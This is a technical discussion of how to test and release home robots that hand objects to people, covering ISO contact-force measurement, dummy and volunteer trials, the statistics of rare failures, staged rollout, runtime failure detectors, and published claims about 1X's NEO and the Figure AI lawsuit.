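HARP-Bench trained ACT entirely in simulation and tested it on a real xArm that put objects in a bin, with 30 trials in each condition. The robot succeeded in 40% of trials when working alone. When a person did part of the job, a policy trained without people succeeded in four trials (13%) and one trained with simulated people succeeded in ten (33%), a difference that may be partly due to luck. When a person interrupted by picking up or holding an object, both policies failed every time. The experiment measured success but not safety, because the team left out the co-presence tasks after finding it couldn't measure the distance between the robot and the person precisely enough.

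## Testing with instruments, dummies and volunteers

Simulated violation rates predict real ones poorly, so a developer also has to test the real robot. The physical tests should be done in order, because each kind puts more at risk than the one before it. The conditions in the table are a judgement based on the hazards described so far.

| Test | What is at risk | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
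| Measuring device | Equipment | For every contact in the risk assessment, the highest reading is below the limit, with a margin for measuring error |
| Dummies and mechanical hands | Equipment | The robot passes every case on a fixed test sheet and still completes ordinary deliveries |
| Volunteers | People | With each object, there is no reading above a limit, no spill and no false release before a riskier object comes in |

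### Measuring blows and clamping

The method for measuring contact comes from ISO's *Robotics* (2023), usually called ISO/PAS 5672. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. The first edition, published in November 2023, is still current. It covers professional robots in industry and services. Consumer robots are outside its scope, but ISO lets testers use the methods on them where appropriate.

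The robot hits or squeezes a measuring device instead of a person. Behind the device's padding are a spring and a force sensor, and a pressure sensor covers the surface. The spring and padding have to give way as the body part would. Tissue is soft at first and then stiffens, which ISO approximated in the final draft with two straight lines:

F₁(d) = c₁(d − d₀)

F₂(d) = c₂(d − d₁) + F₁(d₁)

Here d is the depth of compression. The soft part starts at d₀ and has stiffness c₁, and the stiff part starts at d₁ and has stiffness c₂. To calibrate the device, a technician compresses it at 1 mm per second up to the force limit for a blow and compares its two lines with those of the body part.

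The device may leave out the soft part, which makes its readings too high. But its stiff part may be up to 25% softer than the body, which makes them too low. In the spring model from the section on limits, peak force is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a device 25% softer than the body would read about 13% low. A reading of 250 newtons could correspond to 289 newtons on a real hand, which is over the current limit of 280. A margin of 15% would cover this error.

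Like Fraunhofer, ISO advises testers to take the stiffness values and the limits from the same source.

ISO sorts contacts by how quickly the force rises and whether the body part can recoil:

| | Body part can recoil | Body part is trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Force rises slowly | Push | Pinch |
| Force rises quickly | Impact | Crush |

A body part counts as free to recoil only if the nearest fixed object is at least 50 cm away. The woman in the armchair has a backrest behind her and an armrest under her hand, so most contacts during the tea run would count as pinches or crushes.

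The peak force on a hand depends heavily on whether the hand is free to move. If the arm from the earlier example hits a free hand at 0.5 metres per second, the model gives a peak of about 100 newtons, compared with about 320 if the hand is trapped against the armrest. A device bolted to a table imitates the trapped hand, so its reading is about three times too high for a free one. The specification allows testers to mount the measuring part so that it can move, or to convert the reading from a fixed device.

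Testers don't normally have to measure pushes, because people can usually step away from them. This exemption is reasonable for factory workers, but the specification doesn't cover falls. A home-robot maker should therefore measure pushes anyway and compare them with the balance data from Sturnieks and colleagues.

### Where to measure, how fast and with what in the robot's hand

ISO lists the arm's links and joints, the gripper and the object it holds as typical places for contact. Where a body part could be trapped, testers measure pressure at the sharpest curve, which may be on the furniture instead of the robot. These measurements would suit the tea run:

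| Contact | Type | In the robot's hand | Movement to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug rim on a hand lying on the armrest | Crush | Mug full of cold water | Arm moving down |
| Robot's knuckles on the chest | Crush | Full mug | Arm nearly straight, moving along its own length |
| Finger between the mug handle and the gripper | Pinch | Full mug, then an empty one | Firmest grip the controller allows |
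| Robot's elbow on a standing person's shoulder | Impact | Nothing | Robot turning to leave |
| Fork handle on the back of the hand | Crush | Fork, tines towards the robot | Arm reaching forward |

The object matters because it adds mass and often has the narrowest edge. The arm's pose matters because a nearly straight arm can't fold easily when it hits something end-on, so more of its mass contributes to the impact. The specification has a separate clause for gaps that are too narrow for a standard device, such as the one inside a gripper.

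The test speed should be the highest speed the control layer permits at that distance from a person, plus the speed of the person's movement. If the arm may move at 0.3 metres per second and a hand reaches towards it at 0.5, the test speed is 0.8. The speed limiter would stop the arm from moving that fast, so engineers would have to raise the limit for the test or mount the device on a moving sled. They should also test slow squeezes, because the force limit is lower for these and a robot that detects contact by a sudden jump in force may miss a gradual increase.

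Engineers should script these movements, because a learned policy may steer around the device or approach it more gently than it would approach a person when it performs badly. The scripted test measures the worst contact the control layer allows, whatever the policy does.

### The impact tests alleged in the Figure AI lawsuit

Impact tests are part of a legal dispute over the humanoid maker Figure AI's plans for home robots. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

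In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports that Gruendel says he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot, which moved at "super-human speed" and produced impacts "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel estimated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

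A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The case was still pending in March 2026, according to *Meet Figure AI*, a summary of a CNBC article. Its status since then is unconfirmed.

Even if the figure of twenty times is accurate, it isn't enough to work out the force, because the limit depends on the part of the body. Twenty times Fraunhofer's proposed limit for a blow would be 1,400 newtons for the face, 2,200 for the chest and at least 5,000 for the hand. The reports of the lawsuit don't specify the body part, the measuring device, the arm's speed or whether any speed limits were active.

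A fast arm could plausibly produce forces of this size. In the spring model, the arm from the earlier example would hit a supported head with 1,400 newtons at only about 2.2 metres per second, though the model is very rough at such high forces. This doesn't show that Gruendel's tests produced those results, but it does show why a company should test its robot both with and without the speed limiter. Testing without the limiter shows how much harm it has to prevent, and so how reliable it must be, while testing with it shows what a customer could experience.

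### Dummies and mechanical hands

Once the contact forces are low enough, the learned policy can take control of the arm, but a dummy should still sit in the armchair in place of a person. Developers can then replay cases that would be too risky with people. The dummy needs force sensors where the robot might touch it and an absorbent pad on its lap. Weighing the pad before and after a run shows how much water the robot spilled.

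A mechanical hand can take the mug in place of a person. It has motors to grip and pull, and a sensor to measure the force. It can replay a recorded tug exactly, or add a tremor of several small tugs a second to a slow pull. Replaying a recording on a computer, as the ergoCub team did, shows what the policy would have done, while a test with a mechanical hand also shows whether the robot drops the mug.

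The test sheet below is illustrative. Its numbers come from the armchair example, and a manufacturer would have to set its own. The mug is filled with cold water to 1 cm below the rim.

| Case | What happens | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Child's head | A child-sized head rolls out from behind the chair at the height of the robot's elbow | Nothing touches the head and the lap pad stays dry |
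| Trapped finger | A finger with a force sensor lies between the handle and the gripper as the grip tightens | The force falls below 10 newtons within a second and the mug stays up |
| Receiver lets go | The mechanical hand takes half the weight, then opens | The robot tightens its grip and the mug tilts less than 10 degrees |
| Short tug | The hand pulls with 4 newtons for 0.2 seconds | The robot keeps hold |
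| False support | A tray slides under the mug and carries its weight | The robot keeps hold |
| Lost camera | A cloth drops over the camera while the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second | The arm stops within 15 cm and the pad stays dry |
| Network delay | The link to a remote computer freezes for two seconds | The arm stops and ignores outdated commands when the link returns |
| Sudden lean | The dummy tips forward, face towards the mug | The arm draws back without touching the face or spilling |
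| Caught sleeve | A sleeve hooks over the gripper as it withdraws | The pull stays below 10 newtons and the arm moves back to free the sleeve |
| Power cut | The power fails while both hands hold the mug | The mug stays up, a finger can come free and the robot doesn't fall on the dummy |

The child's head has no force limit because the adult limits don't apply to children. If a manufacturer has limits that cover children, ISO requires testers to follow a separate guide on child safety.

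After a failure, engineers should repeat every test on the sheet, because a change that fixes one case can cause another to fail. For example, a firmer grip may keep the mug from falling when the receiver lets go, but hurt a trapped finger. The sheet should also include ordinary handovers, so that a robot can't pass by staying away from the chair.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend trials with noisy sensors, blocked views and conditions absent from the training data. They also suggest checking whether the robot becomes less cautious once the uncertainty ends. In the lost-camera case, testers would remove the cloth and see whether the robot finishes the delivery.

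Some robots predict how close each action will come to a limit, and dummies are a good way to check those predictions. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest that the robot calculate a lower bound on its safety margin, set so that the real margin should fall below it in no more than a chosen share of trials. If that share is 5%, the real margin should be below the bound in at most 10 of 200 dummy runs. If this happens in 30 runs, the predictions are overconfident and the robot shouldn't use them to choose its speed.

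The main weakness of a dummy is that a camera-based policy may not treat it as a person. A robot could fail the child's-head case because it doesn't recognize the dummy's head as a child's, or pass because it avoids all unfamiliar objects. Testers should therefore first check that the robot detects the dummy about as reliably as it detects people. Dummies also don't flinch, change their minds or steady a tilting mug, so developers eventually need volunteers.

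### Trials with volunteers

Before any trial with volunteers, an independent ethics committee should review the risks, how the researchers will obtain consent and what would make them stop the trial. Volunteers need a simple way to halt the robot, and a member of staff should stand within reach of an emergency stop.

The objects should become riskier in small steps, for example from a foam block to an empty plastic cup, then a lidded cup of cold water, then an open mug of cold water. Nobody has to receive hot tea, because researchers can weigh the spilled water and calculate how badly it would have burned someone at 85 °C. Researchers can test knives with only the mechanical hand until much later, and volunteers may never need to take them.

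At least some trials should be hold-expected, meaning that the robot should keep its grip even when someone touches or tugs the object. Without such trials, a robot that opens its hand at the slightest touch would score 100%, but it would score 50% if half the trials were hold-expected, as in the ergoCub study.

Instructions can also distort the results, as they may have when the ContactRL researchers told participants to be careful. Once the robot has done well with cautious volunteers, researchers should test it with people who are watching television or talking on the phone when the mug arrives. They should also invite people back after a few weeks, since people who are used to a robot may reach earlier or stop watching its hand.

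Most of the studies described so far recruited young or healthy adults, although older and disabled people have the most to gain from a home robot and are often the easiest to injure. Researchers have good reason to protect them from an experimental machine, but if they are always left out, they will first use the robot at home after buying it, with no researcher beside the emergency stop. A reasonable compromise is to let them join, with lower force limits and shorter sessions, once healthy volunteers have completed the same step without an incident. Choi and colleagues' study of people with motor impairments shows that such trials are possible.

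People with advanced dementia are harder to recruit as volunteers because they may be unable to consent. Researchers could begin with people in the early stages who can still decide for themselves, but the results may not apply to someone who no longer recognises the robot.

People may prefer a robot that bumps into them more often, as most did in the radio-assembly study, so researchers should record these as well as ratings:

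- the force on the robot's wrist and fingers, and on the person's hand if the mug has sensors in it
- the tilt of the mug and the weight of any spilled water
- the time between a secure grasp and the release
- every flinch, sudden withdrawal and press of the stop button

The last item comes closest to the evidence of surprise, intervention and protective withdrawal that Pagliarani and colleagues want from studies with people. They also want researchers to report rare and extreme behaviour separately, because one unexplained lunge can matter more than many normal trials.

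### Instrumented test homes

A test home includes complications that a laboratory table lacks, such as a sofa that hides a hand or a second person walking past, and has enough sensors to record what happens. *OMNIROBOTHOME* (Lee, Han and colleagues, April 2026) describes a 23.1 m² furnished room with 48 cameras and two fixed robot arms. The cameras take 30 pictures a second, and a central computer combines the pictures into a 3D model of everyone's body without needing markers on their clothes.

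Lee and colleagues tested how many cameras the room needed by leaving some out. Twelve cameras left large blind spots in the corners and behind furniture. With 30 to 35, body tracking was adequate but some blind spots remained. With more than 40, the system could locate nearly every joint. A home robot that relies on a few cameras in its head will therefore miss much of what happens around it.

Their main safety experiment simulated robot arms sorting food while a person moved around the kitchen, and compared rules for slowing the arms. The simulated person's movements came from recordings of real people.

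| Rule | Steps with an arm too close | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the person | 387.5 | 20 s |
| Slow down if the person is within 0.5 m | 73.5 | 89 s |
| Slow down if the person is within 2 m | 0.5 | 433 s |
| Adjust the zone to the person's speed | 28.5 | 63 s |
| Also remember where people usually approach from | 21.5 | 63 s |

Adjusting the zone was safer and faster than keeping it fixed at half a metre. The 2-metre zone almost eliminated close contact, but a robot that barely moves within 2 metres of people is of little use for handing them things.

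In the middle column, "human hits" is the paper's term for simulation steps in which an arm came within a set distance of the person. One slow brush could count many times, and the numbers don't measure force. The times are also puzzling. The paper defines a cycle as the delivery of all 12 items, yet under the half-metre rule the arms spent 619 seconds per trial in their slowed state, compared with 89 seconds for the cycle. The table is more useful for ranking the rules than for predicting how a real kitchen would run.

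The real arms also handed a watering kettle to someone who had noticed a dry plant, mustard to someone with a hot dog, and a soft drink to someone eating crisps. The robot worked out what each person needed and kept adjusting its path as the person's hand moved. These were demonstrations, with no success rate or contact forces reported.

For safety testing, such a room may be most valuable as an independent check on the robot. Lee and colleagues use the cameras to guide the robots, but a tester could let a home robot rely on its own sensors and use the room's cameras to check what it missed. The cameras could also help measure the distance between robot and person, which Zhou and colleagues couldn't do precisely enough on their real robot.

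However, testers can't use the room's cameras to assess how the robot releases an object. The cameras track objects only about six times a second, so a mug moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 8 cm between updates. Testers would still need force sensors in the mug and the robot's hand.

### Testing the next version of the policy

A contact test applies only to the robot and movement tested. Suppose a robot running the first version of a policy approaches with a bent arm at 0.3 metres per second. With an effective mass of 5.5 kg, the spring model gives a force of about 104 newtons for a blow to the chest. After the policy is retrained, the same robot reaches from further away at 0.5 metres per second, with a straighter arm that doubles the effective mass to 11 kg. The force rises to about 232 newtons with no change to the hardware.

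Pagliarani and colleagues express such a result as a margin:

ρ = 1 − F / F_max

With the current limit of 280 newtons, the margin falls from 0.63 to 0.17. Both versions pass, but the newer one would fail under the 110-newton limit Fraunhofer proposed. A new version could also grip the mug in a different place and expose a sharper edge, or use a higher stiffness and press harder after contact.

More training data doesn't guarantee a safer robot. When Lee and colleagues gave their system more recordings of how people approached, the number of hits fell by half, rose as the share of the data used grew from about 15% to 35%, then fell again. They attribute the rise to a few unusual recordings. If a company had tested the version from just before the rise but released the one from just after it, the test would have overstated the released robot's safety.

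ISO tells testers to repeat the measurements if they modify a robot that has failed. The final draft doesn't specify whether a new policy counts as a modification, but the example above is a good reason to treat it as one.

Not every update needs every test. The scripted measurements cover the worst contact the control layer allows, so they remain valid as long as the hardware, limits and objects stay the same and the tested poses include those the new policy uses. Results from the dummy and volunteer tests depend on the policy's choices, so they don't carry over to a new policy. The mechanical hand makes retesting much easier because it can repeat the same tugs overnight with each new version.

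## How many trials are enough and how to release in stages

Suppose a robot hands over a mug 100 times in testing and never drops it. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a robot that drops the mug once in every 50 handovers on average still has a 13% chance of completing 100 without dropping it.

### What a clean record shows

If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

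(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The last column of the table assumes a household with 20 handovers a day, or 7,300 a year.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be | Failures a year |
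|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | About 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 219 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 22 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.07 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives a slightly higher figure, 16.8%, for 20 clean trials because it uses a two-sided interval.

At one handover a minute, 300,000 trials would take a robot almost seven months without a break. Ten robots with mechanical hands could finish in three weeks, but no study with volunteers could run nearly that many trials.

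One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. In the ergoCub study, the full system wrongly let go in 6 of 50 hold trials (12%), so its true failure rate under those conditions could be as high as 22%.

The bound also holds only if the developer sets the number of trials in advance. Suppose a company restarts the count after every failure and stops once it has 300 clean trials in a row. A robot that fails 1% of the time would reach that streak after about 1,900 trials on average, and the company could then wrongly claim a failure rate below 1%. The company has to count every trial, including those run before engineers fixed something.

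### Repeated trials with the same people

Handover trials are seldom independent, because researchers usually test each volunteer several times. Someone who grips the mug in an odd way will probably do so every time. A standard correction is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ is the correlation between two trials with the same person, from 0 to 1. If 10 people do 10 trials each and ρ is 0.2, the 100 trials count as only about 36 independent ones (100 / 2.8), and the bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to about 8%.

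Running more trials with the same 10 people hardly helps. However many they do, the total never counts as more than 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent trials, so the bound can't fall below about 6%. If 100 people do one trial each, all 100 trials count.

Correlation between trials with the same person makes a large difference to published results. In the ContactRL test, the peak force stayed below 10 newtons in all 360 trials. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on how often the robot would exceed 10 newtons in similar pickups would be about 0.8%. But 12 people did 30 trials each, so with a correlation of 0.2 they count as about 53 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 6%. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because the correlation can't be estimated from trials without failures.

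If one customer in 20 has a tremor that the robot can't handle, there is a 60% chance that a group of 10 volunteers includes nobody like this, and no number of repeats with that group would then reveal the fault. *Physical AI* notes that trials can also be correlated through a shared setup or operator. Replaying one person's tug 300,000 times with a mechanical hand therefore tests the robot thoroughly on that tug but shows very little about how it would handle other people's.

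### Ways to need fewer trials

Developers can reduce the number of trials, but each method adds an assumption that could be wrong.

**Severity classes** let a company demand more evidence for worse injuries. It might require a rate below 1 in 100,000 for scalds but accept 1 in 100 for clumsy handovers that hurt nobody. Showing the 1 in 100 rate takes about 300 clean trials. This approach assumes that mild failures don't lead to serious injuries. A light bump on the hand belongs in the lower class if the hand is empty, but not if it is holding hot tea.

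Testing deliberately hard cases can save far more trials. Suppose short tugs occur in 1 of 100 handovers at home. If the robot holds on through 300 staged tugs, it lets go in at most 1% of such tugs, so they cause a false release in at most 1 in 10,000 handovers. Showing this with ordinary handovers would take 30,000 trials. The calculation assumes that the staged tugs resemble real ones and that the 1 in 100 figure is right, which a company can check only by recording handovers in homes. It also doesn't cover false releases with other causes.

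ErgoCub let go in four of its ten short-tug trials. By the same arithmetic, one short tug per 100 handovers would lead to about 29 false releases a year in one household, though ten trials give only a rough estimate.

Near misses are useful because they happen more often than accidents. If a mug tilts past 10 degrees ten times for every spill, 3,000 trials without such a tilt suggest a spill rate below 1 in 10,000. This assumes that spills build up through tilting. A learned policy that suddenly opens the robot's hand while the mug is level would spill the tea without any near misses beforehand.

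Near misses are one kind of graded score, which records how well a trial went and not just whether it passed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a statistical test that uses graded scores and lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), tests of this type cut the number of trials on real robots by about 45%, and in one case 18 graded trials replaced 80 pass-or-fail ones. These savings apply when researchers are comparing two policies, but not when they need to show that an accident is rare.

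Simulation can also replace some physical trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines simulated and physical trials to calculate a confidence interval for a policy's real performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that running matched trials in simulation and reality saves up to a quarter of the physical trials if the results are closely correlated, and none if the correlation is near zero. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the correlation was high for success but close to zero for safety violations. Simulation may therefore reduce the number of physical trials needed to measure how often the robot delivers the mug, but save almost none when measuring how often someone gets hurt.

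Careful procedure matters as much as the formulas. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which researchers write down the success criteria beforehand, someone else scores the runs, and two policies take turns without the scorer knowing which is which. Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". For example, a policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials may be no better than one that succeeds in 12.

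### Releasing in stages

No company can collect 300,000 varied handovers with real people before it sells a robot. Most of the evidence on rare failures has to come from homes, so the release should begin where a failure does little damage. The stages below are a judgement for the armchair example, and they use the speed calculated earlier for a 44-newton blow to the chest.

| Stage | Objects handed over | Who receives them | Arm speed near people | Supervision |
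|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TV remote, empty plastic cup | Employees and paid testers, all healthy adults without children at home | 0.13 m/s | Someone in the room with a stop button |
| 2 | Also a lidded cup of cold water | Also older people who live with someone | 0.13 m/s | A remote supervisor watches every handover |
| 3 | Also an open cup of cold water | Also people with a tremor or weak grip | 0.13 m/s | A carer at home and a remote supervisor on call |
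| 4 | Also hot drinks in a closed cup | People with a clean record in stage 3 | 0.13 m/s, up to 0.3 for healthy adults | Staff review every alarm and a sample of handovers |

At every stage, the robot should put kitchen knives and open mugs of hot tea on a table instead of handing them over. Within a stage, the company should add new objects and new users at different times. If it adds both in the same week and spills increase, it won't know why.

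A stage needs enough homes as well as enough handovers. Two hundred homes with 20 handovers a day each produce 120,000 handovers in a month. Even if all of them go well, the rule of three also applies to the number of homes, so up to 1.5% (3/200) of future homes could have someone for whom the robot regularly fails.

A remote supervisor can stop a handover from starting but can't react in time to save a dropped mug. The mug falls half a metre in about 0.3 seconds, and the supervisor's reaction time plus the network delay would easily exceed that. Handovers steered by a remote operator shouldn't count as evidence for the learned policy, so the log has to record whether the operator or the policy was in control.

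For every handover, the robot should also log the forces, tilt and stop-button presses recommended for the volunteer trials, along with:

- the versions of the policy and the safety filter
- every correction by the filter and every alarm
- a few seconds of video before and after an alarm, if the household agrees

These records also matter after an injury. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an association for insurance claims professionals, expects injured people to need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the AI model that was running.

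The company should write its rules for withdrawal before the first delivery, when nobody is under pressure to keep the robots running. It should switch off handovers in every home with the same version after a single burn, fall caused by a pull, or force above the limit. For milder failures, it can set a statistical threshold. Suppose it accepts one false release of a cold, lidded cup per 1,000 handovers. Robots that meet that rate would have four or more false releases in the first 1,000 handovers only 2% of the time, so a fourth should trigger withdrawal. While handovers are off, the robots can still put things on a table. In the United States, the company may also have to report the defect.

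### Retesting after an update

Each new policy starts with almost no track record. *Physical AI* points out that even changing how often the controller runs, or how much history the policy receives, alters the system under test. Either change could affect when the robot lets go, even if the network stays the same.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Voice or app menus | Requests, refusals and stop commands |
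| The learned policy, its control rate or its history | Dummy tests, mechanical-hand tests, volunteer trials and a short version of each stage |
| The failure detector | False alarms and misses on recordings it hasn't seen |
| Speed or force limits, or the safety filter | Contact measurements, then everything required for a new policy |
| The hand or arm | Everything |

A company with 1,000 robots could send an update to 10 of them first. If each robot does 20 handovers a day, the 10 will complete 3,000 in 15 days. If none of those handovers fails, the company can estimate that the failure rate with the update is below about 1 in 1,000 in those 10 homes. There is time for this check between monthly updates but not weekly ones.

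A company can keep using more of its test results if it leaves some parts of the system unchanged. For example, tests of the conventional load check on the release remain valid when the policy changes, as long as they didn't depend on how the old policy held the mug.

### Failure detectors

While the robot is working, a separate program can check for signs that the policy is about to fail. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language-action models and finds that their internal activity looks similar in failed runs of quite different tasks. At every step, a small network turns this activity into a failure score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

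SAFE sets the threshold by applying conformal prediction to a sample of successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains a simple version that takes the highest score from each run. With 99 successful runs and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, if it comes from the same conditions as the sample.

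There is no similar guarantee for misses, because the sample contains no failures. Developers have to measure the miss rate separately, on recorded failures. SAFE's best average ROC-AUC on unfamiliar simulated tasks was 78%. That is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing would give 50%.

A failure detector's performance can drop sharply when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested one such detector, SAFE, on a real arm with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. With the policy π0, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures that the detector caught. An alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed.

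Rajaprakash and colleagues trained and calibrated the detector on runs with similar changes, which raised its score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's. With another policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81 and the constant alarm 0.77. A constant alarm is useless in practice, but a detector that scores lower than one is hard to trust in an unfamiliar living room.

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose the robot fails once in 1,000 handovers, and the detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs. In 10,000 handovers, it would catch eight failures, miss two and raise about 500 false alarms. If the robot responds to each alarm by putting the mug on the side table, the false alarms are a small nuisance, causing about one unnecessary detour a day. But if each alarm calls a carer, the carer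 will soon stop responding to them.

The alarm also has to come early enough to prevent a spill. A warning that the robot has misjudged the woman's reach can still do that, but one that arrives as the robot's fingers open is too late. *FailureSpot* (2026) measures both a detector's accuracy and when it first reports a failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested tasks such as putting a cube in a bowl, so their scores don't show how well a detector would recognize a false release.

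### What 1X has published about NEO

Rachman and colleagues report shipments of about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026, for all uses. Few companies sell a humanoid specifically as a household helper. The best known of these robots is NEO, from the California company 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first deliveries due in 2026.

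1X does not appear to have confirmed any customer delivery by early December 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the new factory's robots went first to 1X's own laboratory and internal home tests. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for deliveries to private customers. Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November. Testing robots internally first is a sensible start to a staged release, but tests with 1X's employees probably include few people in their eighties.

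NEO's owners can schedule a 1X employee to teleoperate it through chores it doesn't know. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* notes that NEO did nothing autonomously in a 2025 demonstration for The Wall Street Journal. That November, Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, saw a major gap between what NEO could do and the autonomy 1X had promised. The hardware is less of an obstacle. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands with touch sensing and force control, which a robot needs to track the load as it releases an object, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy. Stewart's article puts NEO at 60% to 70% autonomy but gives no source.

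Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, told the Journal that NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy. This is a good rule for a first release because it removes the worst hazard in the armchair example, as well as the kitchen knife, though it also means that NEO, as Børnich described it, couldn't bring the woman her tea.

The specifications on 1X's *NEO* page, as of February 2026, include some safety information:

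| Published figure | What it shows | What a buyer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Soft body and no pinch points | Joints are covered, and a blow spreads over a wider area | Clamping force between the fingers and an object |
| Head injury criterion below 250 | A blow is unlikely to cause a severe head injury | The speed, the arm's pose and the object in the hand |
| Hand speed of 8 m/s | The fastest the hand can move | The limit near people, and how reliably the robot enforces it |
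| Weight of 66 pounds (30 kg) | It is light for its height of 5 ft 6 in | How often it falls |

The head injury criterion comes from car crash tests. It is the highest value, over any short interval, of:

HIC = Δt × a^2.5

where Δt is the length of the interval in seconds and a is the head's average acceleration in multiples of gravity. A value of 250 corresponds, for example, to 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds. Accelerating a 4.5 kg head that hard takes an average force of more than 2,000 newtons, while Fraunhofer's proposed limit for a blow to the face is 70. NEO's real forces may be far lower, but a value "below 250" doesn't show that they meet the contact limits.

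The hand speed needs similar care. My guess is that NEO's light arm has an effective mass of 1 kg, in which case its hand would carry 32 joules at 8 metres per second. That is 20 times the energy that current limits allow for a blow to the chest. A company wouldn't normally permit that speed near people, but the page doesn't list a lower speed limit for use around them.

Jang and colleagues call NEO the "safest" humanoid on earth without supporting data. The page doesn't give the number of handovers, false releases or falls, so nobody outside the company can apply even the rule of three. They also promise new abilities "with every software update", which makes a public policy on retesting more important.

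Other makers are at a similar stage. Stewart writes that Figure AI put its Figure 03, which has padded limbs and sensitive fingertips, into homes for early tests in late 2025. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that polished demonstrations don't show how robots handle the rare, confusing situations that determine whether they are safe. Rachman and colleagues quote a robotics director at Google DeepMind who expects robots to be part of daily life in 5 to 10 years.

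### A safety case for the hot drink

A company can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that each hazard is under control. Nuclear and railway operators have used safety cases for decades. The company states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and lists what could prove it wrong. Someone independent of the design team should then look for flaws in the argument.

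One branch for the tea run might be the claim that a false release burns someone in at most one in a million handovers of a hot drink. The numbers below are illustrative and are based on a drink in a closed cup and one misleading touch, such as a short tug, in each handover.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy wrongly tries to let go after at most 1 in 100 misleading touches | 300 clean hold trials, each with a different person | Customers touch the cup in ways the volunteers didn't |
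| The separate check on the load wrongly agrees in at most 1 in 1,000 of those cases | 3,000 clean trials with a mechanical hand and the policy forced to signal a release | An armrest or tray carries the weight |
| A dropped cup burns someone at most 1 time in 10 | 30 clean drops onto a dummy's lap | Someone leaves the lid off |

Multiplying the three rates gives 1 in 1,000,000. Testing that rate directly would take about 3 million clean handovers, while these three sets of tests take 3,330 trials. ErgoCub, at 12%, would not pass the first set.

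The saving depends on the failures being independent, and that assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the woman rests her hand on the cup while the armrest carries its weight. The policy may classify her resting hand as a grip, and the load check may register the armrest's support as hers. If this situation occurs in just 1 of 10,000 handovers and both fail each time, it adds one burn per 100,000 handovers, ten times the claimed rate. The company would have to test that situation directly or add a check that doesn't rely on weight, such as asking her whether she has the cup. Each of the three bounds also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 85% sure that all three hold.

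The company also has to decide whether the target is good enough. If 10,000 households each receive three hot drinks a day, one burn in a million handovers means about 11 burns a year. The armrest problem would raise that to about 120.

1X could replace this branch with the claim that NEO never carries anything hot. That claim is easier to defend, but it also needs evidence, because a camera can't reliably distinguish hot tea from cold, and a temperature sensor in the fingertips could miss the heat in a double-walled mug, which stays cool on the outside.
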